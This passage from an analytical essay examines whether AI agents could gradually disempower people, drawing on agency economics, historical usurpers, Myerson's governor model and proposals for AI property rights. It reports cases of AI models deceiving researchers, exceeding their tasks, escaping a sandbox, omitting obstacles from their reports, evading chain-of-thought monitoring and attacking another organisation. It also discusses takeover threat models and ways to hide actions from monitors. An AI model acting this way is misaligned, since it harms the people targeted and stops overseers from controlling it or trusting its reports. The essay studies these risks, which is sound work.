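One proposed remedy is to give everyone a personal AI representative loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing them, but Kulveit has argued separately that they wouldn't be enough. Companies and governments would have representatives too, and could spend far more on computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but both sides rely on human brains, so she can sometimes outsmart it. She would have less chance using a cheap model against the most powerful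 one available. A company could also design its AI systems to work together, while millions of personal representatives would pursue different goals. Kulveit thinks people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

Tom Davidson, who examined Hanson's objection with Carlier, doubts much of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that some people will still own capital when nobody earns wages, and AI can invest it for them. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group of people. He considers this a serious risk but doesn't see why that group would lose control too. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In the rulers' game, delegating would then bring a gain at home instead of a loss of 4.

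Davidson also doubts that the rulers would stay trapped. He argues that only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. They would also meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the child and the king agree to restrain their advisers, and each will delegate permanently if the other cheats. A ruler who cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. Rulers gain nothing overall by cheating if they value next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's.

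This is a strong answer to the one-off game, but it relies on the rulers noticing cheating quickly. If that takes five years, they would have to value next year's payoff just over 80% as much as this year's for the agreement to hold. The agreement fails if a few years' head start gives one ruler a permanent advantage. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that the parties may not agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating. A leader might also knowingly agree to let an AI system take over in exchange for a century of wealth and power first.

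Kulveit also questioned whether leaders would keep real power just because they had formal power. The British government does many things in the king's name that the king doesn't decide. Another participant in the discussion replied that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them. AI systems taking power like that would look more like the violent takeover people already worry about than a gradual loss of influence.

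Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite solving alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson thus doubts that institutions would fail people even with loyal AI. This doubt applies less to Christiano's scenario, where the AI systems are misaligned from the start, and Davidson accepts that competition could make misalignment much harder to deal with.

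### Whether people would stop

Carlier and Davidson gave another argument that principals would protect themselves, which they credited to Ben Garfinkel. If people couldn't hold AI systems to their contracts, they would soon realise this and stop using the systems. We should therefore expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people still use AI. One reader called this plausible but debatable. People would have to notice the problem and have an alternative better than carrying on. The owner of the haulage firm wouldn't stop using a system that cost her 90, because she would lose the 30 she still gets from it.

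Several times in 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to stop. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code. It later said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training runs on hold after the two-week pause, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place.

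In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

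OpenAI also shelved a release in late September, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. The model didn't follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

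These decisions support Garfinkel's argument. OpenAI noticed its agents overstepping their limits and stopped work it wanted to do, despite the cost and strong competition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had said that pacing development would make sense. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, and the pauses are a small example of people interrupting it.

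But OpenAI stopped only briefly, and it never went back to working without AI. It launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about a week before the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In the haulage example, this is like the owner rejecting one AI system and waiting two months for another, which is much easier than doing without AI.

GPT-6.2 Astra didn't clearly solve the problem, either. OpenAI had told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain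 of thought. Because the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes protections OpenAI added, including Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

OpenAI was under a lot of pressure to release something. The launch came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It advertised the model as better than Anthropic's most powerful one at multistep professional work, for a fraction of the cost, and charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't prove that competition made OpenAI release the model too soon, since the company might have judged the new safeguards good enough even without a rival.

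An economist could also argue that competition helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission, so releasing it might have driven customers to Anthropic. This is a good reason to expect developers to hold back models that harm their customers, but there is less reason to expect it when models mainly harm others, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

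Garfinkel's argument also requires people to notice that something is wrong, because a company can't stop using an agent over misconduct it never sees. OpenAI has found enough unauthorised activity by its agents to notify more than 100 organisations. But METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, although the two organisations had not verified this.

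### How replaceable people are now

Most principals can still use a human instead of an AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. That share would be much lower if nobody needed human workers. But large changes in a few jobs might not show up in that average, and the jobs that matter most for Christiano's scenario are building and checking AI systems.

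AI has taken over more of that work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

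If Anthropic stopped using Claude tomorrow, its researchers could presumably take over the 26%, since people were leading nearly all of the work six months earlier. They might be much slower, and they may rely on Claude for parts of the work that they lead themselves. The 26% therefore measures how much Anthropic chooses to delegate, not how much it would lose if it stopped. To estimate the value of the human alternative, we would need to know how much longer the same research takes without AI and how harmful it is to fall behind a rival in the meantime. OpenAI's pauses could have provided some evidence, but "great cost and delays" is too vague to show how large the cost was, or how much of it came from doing without the models.

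## Gains that accumulate and contracts that cannot be enforced

Many replies to Hanson try to show that AI agents would cost their principals far more than human agents do. But when Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, he said it didn't. He thought people could keep getting richer in absolute terms, but ordinary rents would make AI systems rich too, and people's share of influence over the future would shrink. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict.

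Conflict, whether a war or a race for scarce resources, could leave people worse off in absolute terms. Agency models don't include such losses. As Carlier and Davidson explain, if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, that is very bad for the principal, but it isn't an agency rent.

They weren't sure why people should care about their share of influence rather than the total amount. Their best guess was that share matters because resources are finite and one party's influence comes at another's expense. For example, a family whose savings have doubled can still lose a house at auction to a bidder whose savings have tripled.

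### What the 2019 post claimed

Hanson did not think Christiano's original post made this argument. In the discussion under Hanson's reply, Christiano pointed to his description of the outcome, in which human values become one of many forces in the world, and not a particularly strong one. He thought this differed little from AI systems saving until they controlled most capital, the older worry that Hanson had set aside.

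Hanson answered that the fear of losing relative wealth to machines is very old, while Christiano had presented his worry as new. Christiano's post described people getting what they could measure instead of what they wanted, and machines that seemed helpful while learning subtle ways to gain influence. Hanson saw these as plainly agency problems.

Carlier and Davidson accepted Christiano's explanation but said the original post hadn't made it clear to them either. The post said that proxies would diverge over time from what they were meant to measure, and that people would be getting richer "for a while", which suggests that they eventually get poorer. Carlier and Davidson therefore called Hanson's interpretation reasonable. Ben Garfinkel seems to have read the post the same way when he objected that life has kept improving.

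So Hanson had good grounds for his reading. But the later version is harder for him to answer, because it incorporates his claim about the size of rents. It depends mainly on AI systems being able to keep what they earn and saving a larger share of it than people do.

### How ordinary rents add up

Suppose people own all the capital in the world, AI systems manage it, and it returns 10% a year. The AI systems keep 5% of the return on people's capital as rent. People get the other 95% and save half of it. The AI systems spend nothing and reinvest everything they have, also at 10%.

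People's wealth grows by 4.75% a year, while the AI systems' wealth grows by 10% plus whatever new rent comes in. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after t years is

(k × r / d) × (e^(d × t) − 1)

where r is the return on capital, k is the share of people's return that the systems keep, and d is the gap between r and the growth rate of people's wealth. Here r is 0.10, k is 0.05 and d is 0.0525. The AI systems start with nothing and are as rich as people after about 47 years. By then people are nine times richer than they were at the start.

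| Share of the return that AI systems keep | Share of income that people save | Years until AI wealth equals human wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | half | 78 |
| 5% | half | 47 |
| 50% | half | 12 |
| 5% | all | 139 |

After 47 years, these agents have made people about 9.1 times richer. Perfectly loyal systems would have made them about 10.2 times richer, so people have lost about 11% of the wealth they could have had. This loss is the usual measure of what agents cost, and an economist who looked only at it could fairly call it modest, although the agents now own half of everything.

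The size of the rent matters less than the difference in saving. Cutting the rent from 5% to 1% delays the moment of equality by only 31 years, but if the AI systems also spent half their income, they would need about 277 years to catch up. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would presumably save, because wealth is a way to get influence. A system that wanted computing power for some immediate purpose might use it all at once.

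The example leaves out a lot. Returns on capital would probably fall as capital accumulated, and people might save more once they saw what was happening. They could also tax AI wealth. If they could collect an annual tax of 6.25% and spent the proceeds, AI wealth would stay below half of human wealth forever.

### Who would keep the rents

If the owners of AI systems take the rents, AI wealth stays at zero and the systems never catch up. Hanson thought something like this quite possible. In remarks that Carlier and Davidson quote, he compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. The wealth that AI generates could go to the owners of capital in the same way. Christiano agreed with Hanson that AI systems would become rich through agency rents rather than simply by becoming cleverer.

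But an owner can't always take a rent without losing the work it motivates. The salesman prepares because he expects to come out 10 ahead, so he would stop if the firm's owner took that 10 every time. Hanson's comparison works best for AI systems that do good work whether or not they get anything for it. Slaves sometimes earned rents too, and Carlier and Davidson thought those cases worth studying.

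A system that its operator switches off after each run can't accumulate much, but Carlier and Davidson pointed out that other systems could put money in a bank account, buy and run more hardware, or gain influence over people. Owners would find it easier to confiscate a system's money than to take away the trust it had built with a thousand customers.

AI systems can also accumulate control of capital without owning it. Suppose investors own every share in a company that only its AI managers understand, and the managers decide how much profit to reinvest. The investors' wealth grows on paper, but they may not be able to withdraw it or change what the company does. The arithmetic above could then apply to control of capital, even if the law never let an AI system own anything.

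### Child kings and their protectors

People can collect a tax or dismiss a manager only if they can make the agent comply. Economists usually assume that they can. Carlier and Davidson quote a textbook that assumes a court perfectly enforces any lawful contract between two parties in a market economy.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that Hanson's objection depends on this assumption. Economists mostly study agents who face strong institutions and expect punishment if they go too far. In politics, where institutions have often been weaker, agents have betrayed their principals completely. Armstrong answered Hanson's example of the twelve-year-old monarch with real ones:

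- Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed.
- The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days.
- Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. He had come to the throne as a small child but was an adult by then.

A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected cases that went wrong. Advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, as Armstrong had said, so the examples might only show that delegation is risky for everyone. If advisers depose child and adult rulers at the same rate, that is some evidence that a gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't make things worse. Hanson similarly said that a few examples hardly show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter.

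The commenter was right to ask for rates, though they would be hard to interpret. Suppose advisers deposed 20 of every 100 child rulers and 10 of every 100 adult ones. Lack of wisdom might explain the difference, but a child also has no record of rewarding supporters or leading an army. Equal rates wouldn't show that wisdom makes no difference, because courts may have guarded children more carefully. And as the commenter acknowledged, the advisers in both groups were about equally wise, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when advisers become much wiser than any human.

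The average risk per agent can also understate the total risk. Another reader of Armstrong's post thought that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while Christiano worried that at least one powerful system would be. If a king has 20 ministers, each with an independent 1% chance of overthrowing him, he has an 18% chance of being overthrown. This reader expected smarter agents to bring both better successes and more damaging failures.

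Hanson disputed the claim that economists had ignored such cases, saying that plenty of agency research does not rely on enforceable contracts and that scholars of law and politics use the same theory. He also advised Carlier and Davidson to look for strange past situations that resembled the strange future they had in mind. They agreed, and thought that cases of leaders killed by their own guards matched many AI scenarios better than the usual economic models did.

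### The price of loyalty

*Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson, 2015) analyses agents of this kind. A prince appoints governors who can secretly take bribes or openly rebel. No court has authority over the prince, so he has to make loyalty worth more to the governors than rebellion.

Suppose a governor would gain 300 by rebelling. Secret corruption would bring him 20 a year, but it would also raise the rate of costly crises in his province from one every ten years to three. The prince sees the crises but not the corruption. To make corruption unprofitable, each crisis has to cost the governor

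20 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 100

in future rewards. But if the rewards he can look forward to ever fall below 300, he will rebel. The prince therefore has to promise him at least 400, so that he can take 100 away after a crisis and still leave 300.

If a second crisis followed, the prince couldn't take another 100 without provoking a rebellion. In an early version of the model, he solves this by summoning the governor to court, where rebellion is impossible, and holding a lottery. With a probability of three in four, the prince restores the governor's promised rewards to 400. Otherwise, he dismisses the governor with nothing. The governor expects 300 on average, so the crisis has cost him 100 as intended.

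The prince is tempted to dismiss governors because a new governor will pay him for the vacant post. Governors will trust him only if other officials can watch their trials and see that he judges fairly. Myerson uses this to explain why traditional monarchs accepted constitutional limits on their power.

The prince also does better by promising governors future rewards than by paying them now, up to the most they trust him to pay. Suppose that limit is 1,000 and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. A governor who starts at 400 and has no crises reaches the limit after about 14 years, and from then on he collects 60 a year. He would then face a trial only after seven crises in quick succession. Myerson found that such officials can eventually become an aristocracy whom the ruler owes a great deal and rarely replaces. Rents therefore also accumulate in this standard economic model, where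 the principal is perfectly rational.

The reward a prince must promise to keep a governor loyal rises with the chance that a rebellion would succeed. Suppose a successful rebel takes everything the prince has, worth 1,000, and a failed one gets nothing. With a 10% chance of success, rebelling is worth 100, and promised rewards of 200 are enough to keep the governor loyal and honest. With a 95% chance, rebelling is worth 950, and the prince would have to promise 1,050, which is more than he has, so no promise will work.

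Hanson's statement that agency models typically give modest rents is compatible with this, because most of those models don't let the agent rebel. He could add that the governor becomes expensive because of his army, not his intelligence. But an AI system's intelligence may be hard to separate from its power to rebel, since a more intelligent system would probably be better at planning a rebellion and hiding the plan.

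The model also requires governors to believe the prince's promises. AI systems would have less reason to believe our promises, because they can't go to court, and a developer can retrain a system or delete it before any reward is due. If the trusted limit in the example fell below 400, the prince couldn't keep even the original governor both honest and loyal.

### Contracts without a court

Economists call a bargain a *self-enforcing contract* when both sides keep it only because they gain from dealing with each other again. Suppose an AI system gets 10 a year from working with a person and discounts the future at 5%. Continuing the relationship is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200 to it. If cheating would end the relationship, the system will not cheat for a gain of less than 200.

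Carlier and Davidson doubted that such contracts would help. AI systems too powerful for the police and the army to restrain would probably gain little from dealing with people repeatedly. A system could make a copy of itself to do the person's part of the work, force the person to do it, or deal with other AI systems instead. The 10 a year would shrink towards zero, so a very small temptation would be enough to make the system cheat.

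This seems right about systems that no longer need people for anything. Before that point, they might depend on people for electricity, chips or legal permission to operate, so a self-enforcing contract could work for a while. It would protect people less and less as the systems became able to supply these things themselves.

Carlier and Davidson were more optimistic about ordinary contracts. They thought courts could still enforce them if AI systems were about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems did the enforcing. They also relied on Garfinkel's argument that people would stop using systems they couldn't hold to their contracts.

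If AI systems do the enforcing, people need to be able to trust them. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and would fight any war. He also expected them to catch and correct most of one another's bad behaviour and to handle ordinary law enforcement, because events would move too quickly for people. He did not think this was bad in itself, and he expected it even if things went well. But he thought that if all of these systems, including those responsible for law enforcement, wanted to disempower people, they would probably succeed.

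Christiano thought people would probably have been all right if every deep learning system had turned against them at the time of the talk. The danger he described therefore depends on how much people hand over to AI systems and on whether similarly built systems would fail together.

He also explained why punishment might not work as intended on an AI system. Suppose a system damages a server while trying to get a good score, and its developers respond with a low score. The system might learn not to damage servers, or it might learn to make sure nobody notices. Either would avoid the low score, and Christiano didn't know which one training would produce. An employee who is fined can also learn to hide the damage, but his employer can at least rely on police officers and judges who didn't go through the same training.

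### Relying on law

Ten years before his exchange with Christiano, Hanson gave a more general reason not to worry about what AI systems want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) imagines someone who has to leave her country and choose another. She would look for a place where she could prosper without fearing for her life or property, not one where people were weak and stupid or answered questions about their values as she would. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way, preferring capable ones that obey a law both sides accept.

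Once robots are far more capable than people, we would be like retirees choosing where to live. We would have few skills to offer and would need the locals to respect our savings. *Prefer Law to Values* suggests that robots might respect them, because robots can't easily discard the law they use with us if they also use it to keep the peace among themselves. In a rich enough world, even modest savings would let people live comfortably, though without a central role.

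Hanson made a similar case in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. Over recent millennia, people have used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers who look, talk and act differently. The strangers need only be similar enough to use these methods too.

Readers raised two kinds of objection. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what you gain by trading with the world economy with what you would gain if that economy's dearest wish were to please you. Shared values would be far better than trade under law, if we could get them. But this doesn't show that law would fail to protect us, and Hanson could answer that law is the more realistic aim.

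Christiano objected that property rights aren't that secure. He was thinking particularly of space, where those rights are very weak, so people might lose their claim to the stars even while their income grew. Hanson replied that nobody has bothered to define property rights there because hardly anyone can use them yet, and that people will work harder to protect them once they become valuable. This assumes that people will still have enough power to protect them then.

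Another participant thought that Hanson and Christiano cared about different outcomes. In this reading, Hanson mainly wanted to avoid a violent breakdown of property rights, and would accept a comfortable retirement in which people had little influence. Christiano wanted people or their values to have a central influence over the universe, so he saw that retirement as a great loss. If this is right, better models of agency costs could settle only part of their disagreement.

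### Property rights for AI systems

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a test of when stealing from people would be profitable. Suppose someone's property is worth 100 and taking it would cost 20. A thief with no other use for the owner would take it unless the owner would produce more than 80 with it. Once AI systems can do everything better than the owner can, only the cost of taking the property protects her. The writer had doubted that law could restrain AI systems much more powerful than people, but came to partly agree with Hanson's view.

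Some recent proposals would give AI systems more to lose. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under current law people and AI systems would be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two rulers with clever advisers. Each side would do best to destroy or permanently disempower the other, although the conflict would badly harm both. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Many small, profitable deals could then give each side a reason to leave the other alone.

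Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, goes further in *The case for AI property rights* and argues that such rights could protect people even when AI systems have no use for human work. He thinks theft would make every other owner fear being next. His example is Alaska, whose residents and businesses own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because property everywhere would become less secure, and people would work and invest less.

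The argument gets stronger in one respect as people become relatively poorer. Suppose the world's wealth totals 10,000, of which people own 100 and AI systems own the rest. AI systems that stole the 100 would still lose overall if the theft lowered the value of their own 9,900 by more than about 1%. A smaller human share therefore gives AI systems less to gain from theft, although it also leaves people with less to defend themselves.

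It is hard to know whether the theft would cost 1%. Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and almost all the land. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But a world war had just devastated the country and a civil war was under way. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running farms and factories, and those people would produce less afterwards.

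This is close to Filan's main objection. If people no longer do anything useful, AI systems could take their property and leave the rights of every productive AI system intact. The line between the two groups would be clear, so productive systems would have no reason to fear being next.

Assadi answered that today's productive systems will become obsolete too. A system that has saved for years would then be in the same position as people are now, and would regret having helped establish that owners who don't work can lose everything. Assadi also asked why, if upgrades could keep AI systems from becoming obsolete, people couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan answered that engineers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain.

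They also discussed a world in which the best AI systems do 60% of the work and can never become obsolete, while weaker ones do the other 40%. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the best systems could attack the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A conquering country can't use captured land to produce more of its own citizens so quickly. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their computers first.

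People's treatment of animals is an awkward case for Assadi. He argues that we don't trade with ants because they can't understand an offer, while people can understand one and would keep whatever rights they could understand. He compares this to a man selling ice cream on the beach, who is safe from Amazon despite knowing nothing about its corporate structure. But Filan suggested that pigs seem to understand that they don't want to die, and we kill them anyway. By Assadi's reasoning, people should worry that AI systems will follow their example. He admitted that people don't act on this worry, but said that most have never thought about it, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. This is possible, but Filan observed that even most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian.

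Assadi accepts that his argument could fail if a single system were far ahead of all others, because it would have nobody to fear, so he relies on AI progress being fairly gradual. The argument could also fail if AI systems coordinated almost perfectly, because they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He doubts that they could, because even rational parties have private information and can't always commit to their promises. The copies that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without enforceable promises, though they had no property to fight over.

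Assadi worries most about the historical case of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. British settlers shared no legal system with the Tasmanians and found no authority to negotiate with. The settlers killed many Tasmanians in a short war and removed most of the survivors from their land. He concludes that AI systems are most likely to take everything if a separate and very powerful AI society suddenly meets ours, and least likely to if many kinds of system have developed inside mixed organisations under the same law.

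Companies might also stop building AI systems that could keep their wages. Filan had earlier wondered whether a similar proposal was really a way to pause AI development. Assadi replied that companies could still profit from systems that chose to hand over what they earned, which would give developers a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that a company able to train such a system could probably train it to do whatever the company wanted, so property rights would hardly be necessary. Assadi thought these rights would still matter later, because AI systems' values might drift over many generations.

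Property rights would also let AI systems keep their rents openly. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable systems with such rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether people remain better, or at least relatively better, at producing some things. Economists have observed that as factories become more productive, services that are hard to automate can take a growing share of spending. People might therefore still earn a good living from such work.

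Assadi wants his argument to hold even if nobody hires people for anything. People would then live on the return from what they own, after paying the AI systems that manage it. If the systems charged half the return instead of 5%, the systems would be as rich as people after about 12 years. People would be about a third richer by then, and much closer to the comfortable but marginal retirement that Hanson had in mind.
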